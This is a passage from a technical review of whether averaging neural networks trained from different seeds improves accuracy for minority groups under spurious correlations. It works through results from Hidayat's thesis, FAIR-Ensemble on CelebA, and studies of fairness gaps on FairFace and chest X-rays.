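Even with a single shortcut, members can differ if that shortcut is hard enough to learn. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied this difficulty. Hidayat cut MNIST digits out of CIFAR-10 photos, so that each digit appears as a black silhouette on a photo. Each of the ten digits has its own N photos, which no other digit uses. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly by memorising which photos go with which digit. This takes ten photos when N = 1 and 640 when N = 64, so the shortcut becomes harder to learn as N grows, while the digit stays the same.

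In the main test, Hidayat kept the training photos but shuffled which digit each set went with, so 3s might appear on photos that had gone with 7s. A network that had memorised the photos would then answer "7". The test set therefore resembles a minority group with no training examples. Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of predictions that match the digit the photo went with in training. A second test used new photos, so the networks had no memorised background to follow.

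The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters. Hidayat created five versions of the dataset for each N and trained four ensembles of eight networks on each version. The training loss was the mean squared error between the network's outputs and the correct label. The table gives average accuracies for one network and for an ensemble of eight. The last row gives accuracies for networks trained with cross-entropy, calculated from the differences Hidayat reports between the two losses.

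| Photos per digit (N) | Test and loss | 1 network | 8 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shuffled, squared error | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | Shuffled, squared error | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 4 | New photos, squared error | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Shuffled, cross-entropy | 38.2% | 37.3% |

With very few photos per digit, the background-follow rate was close to 100%, and averaging either did not help or slightly reduced accuracy. Averaging helped a little at N = 4 and most at N = 8, where accuracy rose by 17.1 points, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (8.4 to 26.8 points). From N = 32 onwards, a single network already classified more than 91% of the shuffled images correctly, which left little room for improvement.

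One would expect this pattern from q(x), the chance that a network trained from a random seed classifies an image correctly. When the photos are easy to memorise, q is close to zero on most shuffled images, so the networks make the same errors. When there are too many photos to memorise, q is close to one. In between, whether a network classifies an image correctly depends more on its seed. Hidayat also formed random groups of two or four from the eight networks. The groups' accuracy varied most at intermediate values of N, where the gains were also largest.

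At N = 8, the background-follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The drop must come from averaging the members' predictions, not from the members relying less on the background, because Hidayat trained each of them independently, just like a single network.

For eight networks, the accuracy of 88.4% and the background-follow rate of 16.3% add up to 104.7%, which is impossible if every photo points to a wrong digit. The shuffling probably left some digits with their own photos, since randomly reassigning ten sets leaves one in place on average. If this happened to a tenth of the test images and the networks got all of those right, accuracy on the images with misleading photos would have risen from about 68% to 87%. That gain is slightly larger than the reported one, but both accuracies are lower.

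Two networks gave most of the gain seen at N = 8. A vote between two networks is no better than one network, so the improvement must come from averaging probabilities. Perhaps networks that recognised the digit were more confident than those that followed the photo. With ten classes, the average could also be right when both networks were wrong, but this is less likely if both had memorised the same photo, because they would choose the same wrong digit.

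The same reasoning may explain why averaging at N = 4 added 21.9 points with new photos but only 4.6 points on the shuffled images. A familiar photo in the wrong place leads every network that has memorised it to the same wrong digit, whereas a new photo has no digit attached to it, so the networks' wrong answers are probably more scattered and easier to outweigh. Hidayat did not report which wrong digits the networks predicted, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, tests with unfamiliar backgrounds will overstate how well ensembles do on minority groups, whose backgrounds are familiar and misleading.

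### Training loss and network size

The 17-point gain depends on the training loss. With cross-entropy, averaging eight networks produced no gain, and the ensemble classified only about 37% of the shuffled images correctly. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at N = 16, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.9 points.

Part of the difference is that cross-entropy networks followed the photos for longer as N increased. A single cross-entropy network needed N = 16 to get more than half of the shuffled images right, while a squared-error network needed N = 8. But this does not explain why the best gain with cross-entropy was so much smaller. The true peak could lie between the tested values of N, which doubled at each step. Hidayat also used the same high learning rate for both losses, and choosing a rate for each might have given a different result. Still, most of the Waterbirds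 and CelebA networks in the literature use cross-entropy, so the smaller gain is probably more relevant.

Hidayat repeated the shuffled test with two larger networks, both of a type called Wide ResNet. At N = 8, single networks had these accuracies:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on shuffled images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | 71.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 16 layers | 175,000 | 13.0% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 369,000 | 26.6% |

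The larger networks did much worse, possibly because they could memorise more photos. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that networks with many parameters can rely on a shortcut and memorise the exceptions, although here there were no exceptions to memorise. Size does not fully explain the results, because the largest network did better than the middle-sized one.

Two 16-layer networks have 349,000 parameters in total, slightly fewer than one 28-layer network, so an ensemble of two can be compared with a single network of nearly equal size. At N = 16, the 28-layer network was 25.4 points more accurate on the shuffled images than the ensemble, with a confidence interval of 7.4 to 42.5 points. Averaging the two 16-layer networks gained only 2.5 points over using one of them, and this gain could be due to chance.

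This comparison is less reliable than the LeNet results. Some of the larger networks failed to learn the training task properly, and Hidayat excluded any result with less than 90% accuracy on ordinary test images. At N = 16, this removed 6 of 20 results for the smaller network and 1 of 10 for the larger one, so the remaining results may not be typical of the smaller network. The experiment also used ensembles of only two networks, so it does not show how eight 16-layer networks would compare with one network of the same total size.

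### Which case is Waterbirds?

Real datasets can be placed only tentatively on Hidayat's scale by their single-network accuracy. On Waterbirds, standard networks classify 60% to 75% of the worst group correctly, which is close to the 71.3% at N = 8, where averaging helped most. On CelebA the figures are 41% and 48%, closer to the result at N = 4, where averaging helped only a little.

But we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether networks share errors. In Hidayat's experiment, the cross-entropy networks at N = 8 had almost the same accuracy as the squared-error networks at N = 4 (38.2% and 37.5%), yet averaging slightly reduced accuracy for the cross-entropy networks and raised it by 4.6 points for the squared-error networks.

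The shortcuts also differ in kind. Hidayat's networks had to memorise particular photos, each of which appeared in many training images. On Waterbirds, a network can instead learn to tell water from land in general, which may be easy however many different photos there are. How hard that shortcut is to learn depends more on how much easier the backgrounds are to recognise than the birds, and less on the number of backgrounds.

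Hidayat's shortcut also works for every training image, whereas 5% of the birds in Waterbirds are on the "wrong" background. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained networks on a version of MNIST in which colour was a shortcut to the digit. Accuracy was 95% when the shortcut was at half strength and 41% when it was at full strength. The method encouraged ensemble members to disagree, so the figures do not carry over directly to plain ensembles. But they suggest that even an easy shortcut does less damage when it often fails in the training data. If Hidayat's training data included some exceptions, the networks might start to recognise the digit at smaller values of N, and the largest gain from averaging might also occur at smaller N.

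The number of shortcuts and their difficulty may also be connected in Hidayat's data. Each photo is a small shortcut, and a network that cannot memorise all 80 photos at N = 8 may memorise some of them, with the seed determining which. On a test image that uses a given photo, only the members that had memorised that photo would be misled, and the others could outweigh them. Measuring the background-follow rate separately for each photo and network would test this. If the seeds differ in which photos they follow, averaging works because members have learned different shortcuts. If they all follow the same photos but some do so more strongly, the gain comes from differences in how much they rely on the same shortcuts.

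## Measured gains for minority groups on real images

The best-known evidence against the sceptical argument comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks on it with different seeds and averaged their predictions. Accuracy more than doubled on blond men, the group for which the shortcut "men are not blond" gives the wrong answer. They concluded that plain ensembles benefit minority groups most, even if nobody has labelled the groups. That would contradict step 4, that the worst group's errors stay largely intact. But the size of the benefit depends on how it is measured, and in later experiments on faces and chest X-rays, ensembling often widened the gaps between groups.

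### Blond men in CelebA

All the networks were ResNet18s trained to tell blond hair from dark. Average accuracy rose from 92.02% with one network to 94.04% with 20. Accuracy on blond men rose from 9.44% to 21.80%, about six times the average gain in percentage points.

Counting errors gives a different picture. CelebA's standard test set has 19,962 images, and 180 of them show blond men. If the percentages refer to this set, they correspond to the following counts:

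| | All test images | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 19,962 | 180 |
| Errors with one network | 1,593 | 163 |
| Errors with 20 networks | 1,190 | 141 |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 14% |

Averaging removed a quarter of all errors but only about a seventh of the errors on blond men, so their share of errors rose from 10% to 12%. The ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five blond men. Step 4 therefore holds fairly well here, although the gain for this group is not negligible.

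The gain of 12 points may also be too high, because the baseline seems to be a single network that may have been worse than the ensemble's average member. Its accuracy of 9.44% corresponds to 17 out of 180 men, whereas an average over several networks would usually not come to a whole number. The appendix also mentions a single base model shared by all the comparisons. A majority vote can be right on at most twice as many images as its average member, so members that averaged 9.44% could not have reached more than 18.9% by voting, but the ensemble reached 21.80%. Either the average member was better than the baseline, or averaging probabilities worked better than voting would have, perhaps because the members that recognised a blond man were unusually confident. If the members averaged 15%, for example, the gain from averaging would be about 7 points.

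The low starting point is a bigger problem. Single networks trained by Sagawa and colleagues and by Jo and colleagues had worst-group accuracies of 41.1% and 47.7% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 94.8% and 94.9%. Each outperformed the ensemble of 20 on both measures, with about twice its worst-group accuracy. The appendix to *FAIR-Ensemble* gives training details for the other image datasets but not for CelebA, so the reason for the difference is unclear, though pretraining may be part of it.

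A network that gets 9% of blond men right follows the shortcut on almost all of them. We can't assume that averaging would also add 12 points for networks that already get 45% right. Those networks might disagree about more of the men, so averaging could change their accuracy more, in either direction. The direction depends on whether q, the chance that a random seed classifies an image correctly, is above or below one half for most of the images on which seeds differ.

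Ko and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time. On two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, changing only the order of the training images made runs differ about as much as changing everything, while changing only the initial weights or only the augmentation had little effect. On blond men, ensembles that varied the initial weights and the order did as well as those that also varied the augmentation, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for Waterbirds, where ensemble members usually share pretrained weights and differ mainly in image order. But Ko and colleagues point out that order matters more at high learning rates, which they used on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and fine-tuning normally uses a low rate.

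### The ten worst classes

Most of the evidence in *FAIR-Ensemble* concerns whole classes. Ko and colleagues tested six architectures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In each case they compared the ten classes with the highest accuracy to the ten with the lowest. Ensembles of 20 networks raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points on the worst ten classes and by 1 to 4 on the best ten. The table gives the results for two of the architectures. The share of errors removed is calculated from the accuracies.

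| Dataset and network | Classes | 1 network | 20 networks | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | Best ten | 92.0% | 94.2% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | Worst ten | 49.7% | 59.1% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | Best ten | 91.5% | 92.9% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | Worst ten | 44.4% | 57.3% | 23% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | Best ten | 84.2% | 86.6% | 15% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | Worst ten | 16.6% | 24.8% | 10% |
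| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | Best ten | 89.2% | 90.3% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | Worst ten | 26.2% | 38.7% | 17% |

Ko and colleagues mostly report the ratio of the ensemble's accuracy to the single network's. The worst classes improved by 14% to 29% on CIFAR-100 and by up to 55% on TinyImageNet, while the best classes never improved by more than 5%. But this ratio favours classes that start with low accuracy. A rise from 15.2% to 23.6% counts as a 55% improvement, while classes that start at 92% cannot improve by more than 9% even if they reach 100%. The ensemble removed a larger share of the errors in the best ten classes than in the worst ten in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

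The same problem affects results on a version of CIFAR-100 with added noise, snow and other corruptions. Accuracy on the worst classes improved by a relative 20% at the mildest level of corruption and 40% at the most severe. Heavier corruption lowers the starting accuracy, so the relative improvement would grow even if the gain in percentage points stayed the same.

The results for larger ensembles do not have this problem. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising slowly up to 50 networks. This would make sense if the worst classes contain many images for which the networks, taken together, favour the correct class only slightly over another. A small ensemble often gets such an image wrong by chance, and adding networks makes that less likely.

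### Did the worst classes only look bad?

Some classes have the lowest accuracy partly because of an unlucky random seed. If researchers pick the worst classes by a single network's test results and then use those same results as the baseline, those classes will tend to score higher with any other network. This is regression to the mean, and it would inflate the apparent gain from averaging.

*FAIR-Ensemble* gives two conflicting accounts of how it chose the classes. The main text says they were chosen by the accuracy of the base model, which would create this problem. An appendix that lists the classes says they were chosen by the test accuracy of the ensembles of 20. That would create the opposite bias, because classes on which the ensemble happened to do badly would make its gain look too small. This bias should be weaker, since an ensemble's results depend less on luck.

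The baseline here also appears to be a single network. Ten classes together have 1,000 test images in CIFAR-100 and 500 in TinyImageNet, so one network's accuracy on them must be a multiple of 0.1 points in CIFAR-100 and 0.2 points in TinyImageNet. All the single-network accuracies for the best and worst classes are such multiples, which would be very unlikely if they were averages over many networks.

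Picking the worst classes by one network's results may inflate the gain, and the rate at which networks disagree gives an estimate of how much. Two ResNet18s gave different answers on 39.89% of the images in the worst CIFAR-100 classes. If the seed affects each image independently, one class's accuracy should vary between seeds with a standard deviation of at most 4.5 points. Accuracy varies much more between classes, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Assuming bell curves, picking the worst 10 of 100 classes by one network's results would understate their accuracy by about 3 points, compared with a reported gain of 9.4 points. The same calculation for TinyImageNet, which has fewer images per class, gives about 4 of the 8.2 points gained. These estimates would be too low if a seed can shift a whole class at once, for example by making a network label more images "girl" and fewer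 "woman".

So regression to the mean could explain much of the gain, but probably not all of it. The lists of worst classes also suggest that most of these classes really are hard, since boy, girl, lizard, otter and seal are among the worst ten for all six architectures.

The CelebA result does not have this problem, because Ko and colleagues chose blond men in advance for being rare in the training data.

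### Disagreement in the worst classes

Ko and colleagues explain the gains by disagreement between networks. With ResNet18, two networks disagreed on these shares of the test images:

| Dataset | Best ten classes | Worst ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 7.78% | 39.89% |
| TinyImageNet | 9.22% | 33.21% |

Across architectures, disagreement also correlated strongly with the improvement in accuracy (0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet). Ko and colleagues infer that averaging can overcome the networks' poor results on the worst classes because those results do not come from a systemic failure.

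The TinyImageNet figures suggest that this is only partly true. Two networks that disagree on 33% of the images give the same answer on the other 67%. Both can be right on at most about a quarter, because even the ensemble was right on only 24.8%. If the 33% and the 24.8% refer to the same ten classes, two networks must give the same wrong answer on more than 40% of the images in those classes. Different seeds would then share a large part of the failure.

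Weak classes are also a poor substitute for groups that a shortcut misleads. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in every class, and no one has planted a misleading cue in it. Its worst classes are mostly those that look like other classes. A small, blurry photo of a boy could be a girl or a man, and an otter could be a seal. Small differences between networks can decide such close cases, so one would expect networks trained from different seeds to disagree. In CelebA, by contrast, the cue "man" pushes every network that uses it towards labelling a blond man's hair "dark".

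With 100 classes, wrong votes can also split among several classes, so the correct class can win with less than half of the votes. This can't happen on CelebA or Waterbirds, which have only two classes.

Disagreement on blond men would therefore be more informative than disagreement on the worst classes. It would also put an upper limit on the gain from voting, but Ko and colleagues do not report it.

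### When ensembles widen the gap

The experiments in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* used two-class tasks and groups defined by age, gender or race. The researchers trained 1,000 networks: ten per ensemble, across five architectures, four tasks and five repetitions. Three of the tasks were to predict the age, gender or race of people in FairFace, a set of about 108,000 photos. Age was split into under 40 and 40 or older, and race into white and non-white. The researchers also tested the FairFace networks on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 faces. The fourth task was to predict whether a chest X-ray from the CheXpert collection was free of findings.

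They tracked the difference between groups in several ways. For groups A = 1 and A = 0, and with one of the two classes counted as positive:

Statistical parity gap = P(predicted positive | A = 1) − P(predicted positive | A = 0)

Equal opportunity gap = P(predicted positive | A = 1, truly positive) − P(predicted positive | A = 0, truly positive)

The equal opportunity gap is a difference in accuracy between two groups that share a label, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The statistical parity gap ignores the true labels. The average odds gap is the mean of the absolute equal opportunity gap and the absolute difference in false positive rates.

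The table gives the effect of averaging ten ResNet50s, in percentage points. A positive change in a gap means that it widened.

| Images | Task, and groups compared | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age, by gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Age, by race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | Gender, by age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
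| FairFace | Race, by age | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| UTKFace | Age, by gender | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | Race, by age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

Ensembling raised accuracy in every face task and raised the area under the curve on the X-rays by 0.005. Some gaps between groups narrowed, but the largest changes were increases. In the age task, ensembling widened the equal opportunity gap between men and women from 15.3 points for single networks to about 17. The gaps changed mainly where single networks already had a substantial gap, and the changes tended to be larger for larger networks. Ensembles that mixed three sizes of ResNet had similar effects.

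Accuracy rose significantly for both groups in all 15 combinations of dataset, task and group, even where the gap between them widened. The researchers also found no significant fall in the true positive rate and no significant rise in the false positive rate for either group. The worst-off group is usually identified by splitting the images by label as well as by gender, age or race. These two rates determine the accuracy of all four resulting groups, so accuracy did not fall significantly in any of them.

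In the FairFace age task, however, women in the positive age class were the only one of the four groups that did not benefit from averaging. Single networks were already 15 points less accurate on them than on men in the same class. Averaging widened this gap because it raised the true positive rate for men and left it unchanged for women. It lowered the false positive rate for both, and more for women.

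The statistical parity gap needs more caution because a perfect classifier can have one. If more of the men than of the women in the photos are over 40, a classifier that gets every age right will still predict "over 40" more often for men. An appendix says that FairFace avoids such differences between groups, but the reported gaps imply otherwise. If π is the share of truly positive images, and this share is the same for men and women, then

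Statistical parity gap = π · (gap in true positive rate) + (1 − π) · (gap in false positive rate)

This is a weighted average, so it can't be larger than both gaps on the right. For single networks in the age task, those two gaps were about 15.3 and 7.3 points, but the statistical parity gap was 17.3 points, so the true shares must differ between men and women. Part of the statistical parity gap reflects this real difference, so not all of its increase should count as harm. The equal opportunity gap also widened, and it doesn't have this problem because it compares only people in the same true class.

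### Why one group gains more

The explanation in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* is that members differ more in their predictions for some groups than for others. To measure this, the researchers use predictive diversity, averaged over the images in a group g:

Div_g = mean over g of { log[(1/M) Σ_m p_m(y|x)] − (1/M) Σ_m log p_m(y|x) }

Here y is the true class. The first term is the logarithm of the probability the ensemble gives y, and the second is the average of the members' log probabilities for y. For the gull to which three members gave waterbird probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the diversity is 0.057. Diversity is zero if all members give y the same probability, and it is never negative.

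Diversity differed clearly between groups in the tasks where ensembling changed the gaps, but only slightly in the tasks where the gaps stayed about the same.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because predictive diversity is defined as how much averaging lowers the cross-entropy loss. The loss must therefore fall more for a group with higher diversity, but that group's accuracy could still fall too.

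Two controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers used T-shirts and shirts from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and made each image by joining two photos of the same type of clothing. One group's images repeated a single photo, while the other group's combined two different photos, so that networks could learn to use either photo or both. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% but widened the equal opportunity gap from 8.0 to 13.3 points. The group with the repeated photo did not gain significantly.

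In the second experiment, every image had one clear photo. The disadvantaged group had random noise next to it, and the advantaged group had a blend of noise and another photo of the same type of clothing. The researchers increased the second photo's share of the blend step by step:

| Share of second photo | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Equal opportunity gap, one network | Equal opportunity gap, ensemble |
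|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 84.9% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 87.6% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 87.1% | 89.6% | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | 88.0% | 91.0% | 7.9 | 13.3 |

As the second photo became clearer, diversity rose in the advantaged group, and averaging raised accuracy more and widened the gap more. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which averaging works because the images contain several useful features and each network learns only some of them. Averaging would then help groups whose images have more usable features, and those are not necessarily the groups with the lowest accuracy.

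Predictive diversity therefore doesn't show whether averaging will help minority groups. In an ordinary picture of a gull over the sea, the bird and the background both indicate "waterbird", so a network can classify it correctly using either. If the gull is in front of bamboo, the background suggests the wrong class and only the bird indicates the right one. If networks trained from different seeds use different cues, they could disagree on the bamboo picture while agreeing on the sea picture. That disagreement is useful only when enough networks use the bird, which predictive diversity doesn't measure.

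### A separate threshold for each group

Giving members unequal weights did not reliably keep the accuracy gain while removing the extra gap. Weights chosen for best performance on validation data, or based on the size of each member's gap, usually gave results between those of a single network and the plain ensemble.

Using a separate decision threshold for each group worked better. A two-class network normally predicts "positive" when the probability is above 0.5. This established fairness technique instead uses validation data to choose a threshold for each group so that the gap falls to a target. In the age task on FairFace, ensembling had raised the statistical parity gap from 17.3 to 19.4 points. Separate thresholds brought it back to 17.6, while accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 81.8%. For the same task with groups defined by race, thresholds chosen for a target of 5 points lowered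 the ensemble's gap from 11.6 to 6.3, again without a loss of accuracy.

Choosing a threshold works well with ensembles because averaging makes the probabilities more informative. A single network tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, and in one of the tasks any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave it about the same accuracy. The ensembles had a clear best threshold for each group, and it was similar across repetitions.

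In the ten-member example with the gull in front of bamboo, the average waterbird probability was 0.26, below the usual threshold of 0.5. If the threshold for land backgrounds were 0.2, the ensemble would be right, because the two members that ignored the background raised the average above 0.2. This lower threshold wouldn't change any single member's prediction, since each gave a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9.

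The lower threshold would also cause errors on some landbirds on land, so someone has to decide how to trade accuracy on one group against accuracy on the other. The method requires validation images with known labels and groups, and it also needs the group of each new image. For Waterbirds, this means identifying the background, which is easy and doesn't require the bird's true label.

Thresholds chosen on one dataset may fail on another. In the gender task with groups defined by age, thresholds set on FairFace to reduce the gap to 5 points left a gap of 11.7 points on UTKFace. Thresholds also can't help with images that every network confidently misclassifies, because these images have nearly the same average probability as true members of the wrong class.

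### Points, gaps and shares of errors

*FAIR-Ensemble* and *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* reach opposite conclusions about fairness partly because they measure different things. On CelebA, several common measures give different answers for the same pair of predictions:

| Measure | One network | 20 networks | Better for blond men? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond men | 9.4% | 21.8% | Yes |
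| Gap to average accuracy | 82.6 points | 72.2 points | Yes |
| Their error rate divided by the average error rate | 11.3 | 13.1 | No |
| Their share of all errors | 10% | 12% | No |

Gains measured in percentage points can make averaging look especially helpful to a minority group even when it removes the same fraction of errors in every group. For example, if the error rate is 40% for the minority and 10% for the majority, and averaging removes a fifth of the errors in each group, the minority improves by 8 points and the majority by 2, so the gap narrows from 30 to 24 points.

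More generally, let e_min and e_maj be the error rates of the two groups, and let r_min and r_maj be the shares of errors that averaging removes. The gap narrows whenever

r_min · e_min > r_maj · e_maj

A minority group that starts with a far higher error rate can meet this condition with only a small r_min. On CelebA, correcting 4 of the 163 misclassified blond men would have been enough to narrow the gap between their accuracy and the average. In the face tasks, the groups' error rates started much closer together, so a modest difference in the share of errors removed could widen the gap. In the FairFace age task, averaging removed some of the errors on men in the positive class but almost none of the errors on women.

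The relevant measure is the worst-off group's accuracy rather than its gap with the majority, because an ensemble can raise that accuracy while widening the gap, or narrow the gap by making the majority worse. None of these experiments found that averaging significantly reduced the worst-off group's accuracy, and on CelebA averaging improved it. But only CelebA has an obvious shortcut and a group that contradicts it.

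The share of errors removed is more useful for testing the sceptic's explanation. If nearly all of a group's errors remain after averaging over 20 seeds, either the networks have most of those errors in common, or the networks that classify the images correctly are too few or too unsure to change the averaged prediction. The share is a net figure, because averaging can also introduce errors on images that individual networks often classify correctly.

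### Shortcuts, scarcity and difficulty

A network can also do badly on a minority group because the group has few training examples or because its examples are hard to classify. Averaging may reduce these errors more than it reduces errors caused by the shortcut, which is the cause assumed in step 1 of the sceptical argument.

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, isolated the effect of difficulty by merging two CIFAR-100 tasks into a single two-class task. One group came from telling flowers from aquatic mammals, which was easy for a ResNet-18, and the other from telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores, which was harder. The groups had equal numbers of images, and knowing an image's group gave no information about its label, so neither scarcity nor a shortcut between group and label could explain a difference in performance between the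 groups.

The network eventually got every training image right in both groups, but its test accuracy remained lower on the hard one. The difference was also larger than when Bell and Sagun trained a separate network on each group. They call this difficulty amplification and measure it by the ratio

k = d / d̃

where d is the accuracy gap after joint training and d̃ is the gap after separate training. A value above 1 means that training the groups together widens the gap. Bell and Sagun suggest that the same preference for simple functions that makes networks follow shortcuts also makes them favour easy groups. They found larger gaps than expected between racial groups on FairFace's age task too, even with balanced data. Some of the gaps that ensembles widened on that task may therefore have nothing to do with an association between race and age in the training photos.

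An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that a network need not do worse on a rare group if the rule linking images to labels is similar for all groups, because it can learn the rule from the others. In practice, training often favours the majority anyway.

In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) separately varied how much training data each group had and how hard the task was for it. In an artificial two-class task, they reduced men to 20% of the training data and made the task harder for women by flipping 40% of the women's training labels. Averaging up to 20 networks trained from different seeds raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and shrank the gap between men and women from 1.9 points to almost nothing. Both groups improved and the gap narrowed at every level of label noise and every ratio of men to women that they tried.

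One would expect averaging to work on this task, because networks that fit randomly flipped labels make errors around those examples in a pattern that depends on the seed. The task has nothing like a misleading background that would push all the networks towards the same wrong answer.

Claucich and colleagues then tested pretrained ResNet-50s on real images. For CelebA, they removed the known shortcut by using equal numbers of images of blond and dark-haired men and women, then varied the share of men in training. Men were harder to classify even with balanced data. When men made up 80% of the training images, averaging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. On chest X-rays, with 60% women in training, women started behind men but improved by 4.4% with 20 networks and overtook them. The gap was smallest with three networks, then widened in women's favour.

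The 1.5-point gain for men isn't directly comparable to the 12-point gain for blond men in *FAIR-Ensemble*, because Claucich and colleagues averaged their result over blond and dark-haired men and started from pretrained networks. Their result shows that averaging networks can help the weaker group when no obvious shortcut is present, but not how much less it would help with the shortcut left in.

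Scarcity alone probably doesn't explain the 9.44% in *FAIR-Ensemble*. CelebA has 1,387 training images of blond men, more than twice the 500 images per class in CIFAR-100, where a ResNet18 reaches 73.6% accuracy across 100 classes. The network could also learn what blond hair looks like from the 22,880 images of blond women. But the training set has 48 dark-haired men for every blond one, so being a man is very strong evidence of dark hair. Step 1 therefore seems right for most of the errors on this group, even if some photos are hard for other reasons, such as poor lighting or ambiguous hair colour.

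Networks trained from different seeds do not always disagree on difficult images. Bell and Sagun cite earlier work which found that networks with the same architecture tend to do poorly on the same images, whatever their random initial weights. On a badly lit photo, the networks' predictions might vary randomly, or every network might wrongly predict dark hair. Averaging would not help in the second case, just as it does not help when the networks share a shortcut.

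An experiment on CelebA could separate these causes for individual images by training 20 networks on the full training set and another 20 on a reduced set with 1,387 images from each of the four groups. The reduced set would have no more blond men than the full set, but being a man would no longer predict hair colour. Each set of networks would provide an estimate of q for each of the 180 blond men in the test set. If nearly all the networks trained on the full set misclassify a man, but nearly all those trained on the reduced set classify him correctly, the shortcut is the likely cause, and averaging networks trained on the full set can't correct the error. If both sets of networks often misclassify him, his hair is probably ambiguous or his label is wrong.

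## Comparison with larger networks, diversified ensembles and group labels

The computation used to train and average 20 networks could instead be used to train one larger network, or an ensemble whose training forces its members to differ. Someone who knows which images belong to the minority group can also use those group labels directly, which takes far less computation than training 20 networks.

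### One larger network

On ordinary image datasets, averaging networks and enlarging one have very similar effects. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared the average of four ResNet18s with a single wider network on CIFAR-10, using the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network both scored about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder test set.

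The two approaches also helped with mostly the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each approach improved on a single ResNet18 for each image. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect between two equally accurate ensembles.

In a second comparison, Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four networks with single networks, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The single networks' accuracy on shifted images, such as photos from a different source, rose almost linearly with their ordinary accuracy. Averaging raised accuracy on shifted images, but only to the level expected of a single network with the same ordinary accuracy. This held even when the ensembles mixed architectures.

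D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy barely predicted accuracy on pixelated images. This seems to conflict with the linear trend seen across very different networks, but their 50 networks all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the trend would be hard to see among them.

Abe and colleagues did not test a dataset with a known shortcut, and the line may be much less exact on one. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' network and Jo and colleagues' network differed by only 0.1 points in average accuracy but by 6.6 points in worst-group accuracy.

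Their results on disagreement are also relevant to minority groups. An ensemble's uncertainty about an image is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between their predictions. This variance was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but about the same when single members were equally unsure about both. So if every member is confident that a gull in front of bamboo is a landbird, disagreement between members is unlikely to reveal the error.

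In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pretrained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on Waterbirds until the networks fit the training images almost perfectly, and measured worst-group error directly. This error fell with depth and was about 18% lower with ResNet152 than with ResNet18. It is unclear from the wording whether this means 18 percentage points or 18% of ResNet18's error. They report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for standard training on Waterbirds, or an error of about 60%. If ResNet18's error was close to that, a relative fall of 18% would be about 11 points.

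Wider pretrained networks also did better on Waterbirds, and larger pretrained BERT models did better on a language task where words such as "never" are a shortcut. On CelebA, size made no significant difference for pretrained networks. Pham and colleagues also found that changing the depth or width of networks trained from scratch had little effect on any of the datasets. This suggests that the larger networks did better on Waterbirds because they had learned better features in pretraining, not because of size alone.

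Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger networks could do worse on minority groups when training gave those groups extra weight. Pham and colleagues used standard training and found no case where a larger network clearly hurt.

A ResNet152 needs roughly six times as much computation per image as a ResNet18, so a fair comparison would use an ensemble of about six ResNet18s, but Pham and colleagues did not train ensembles. In Hidayat's comparison at equal total size, one larger network clearly beat two smaller ones, though some of the smaller networks had failed to train properly. The 39.5% is far below the 60% to 75% in other papers, so a better training recipe might have given some of the same improvement without a larger network.

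### Fifteen classifiers on one network

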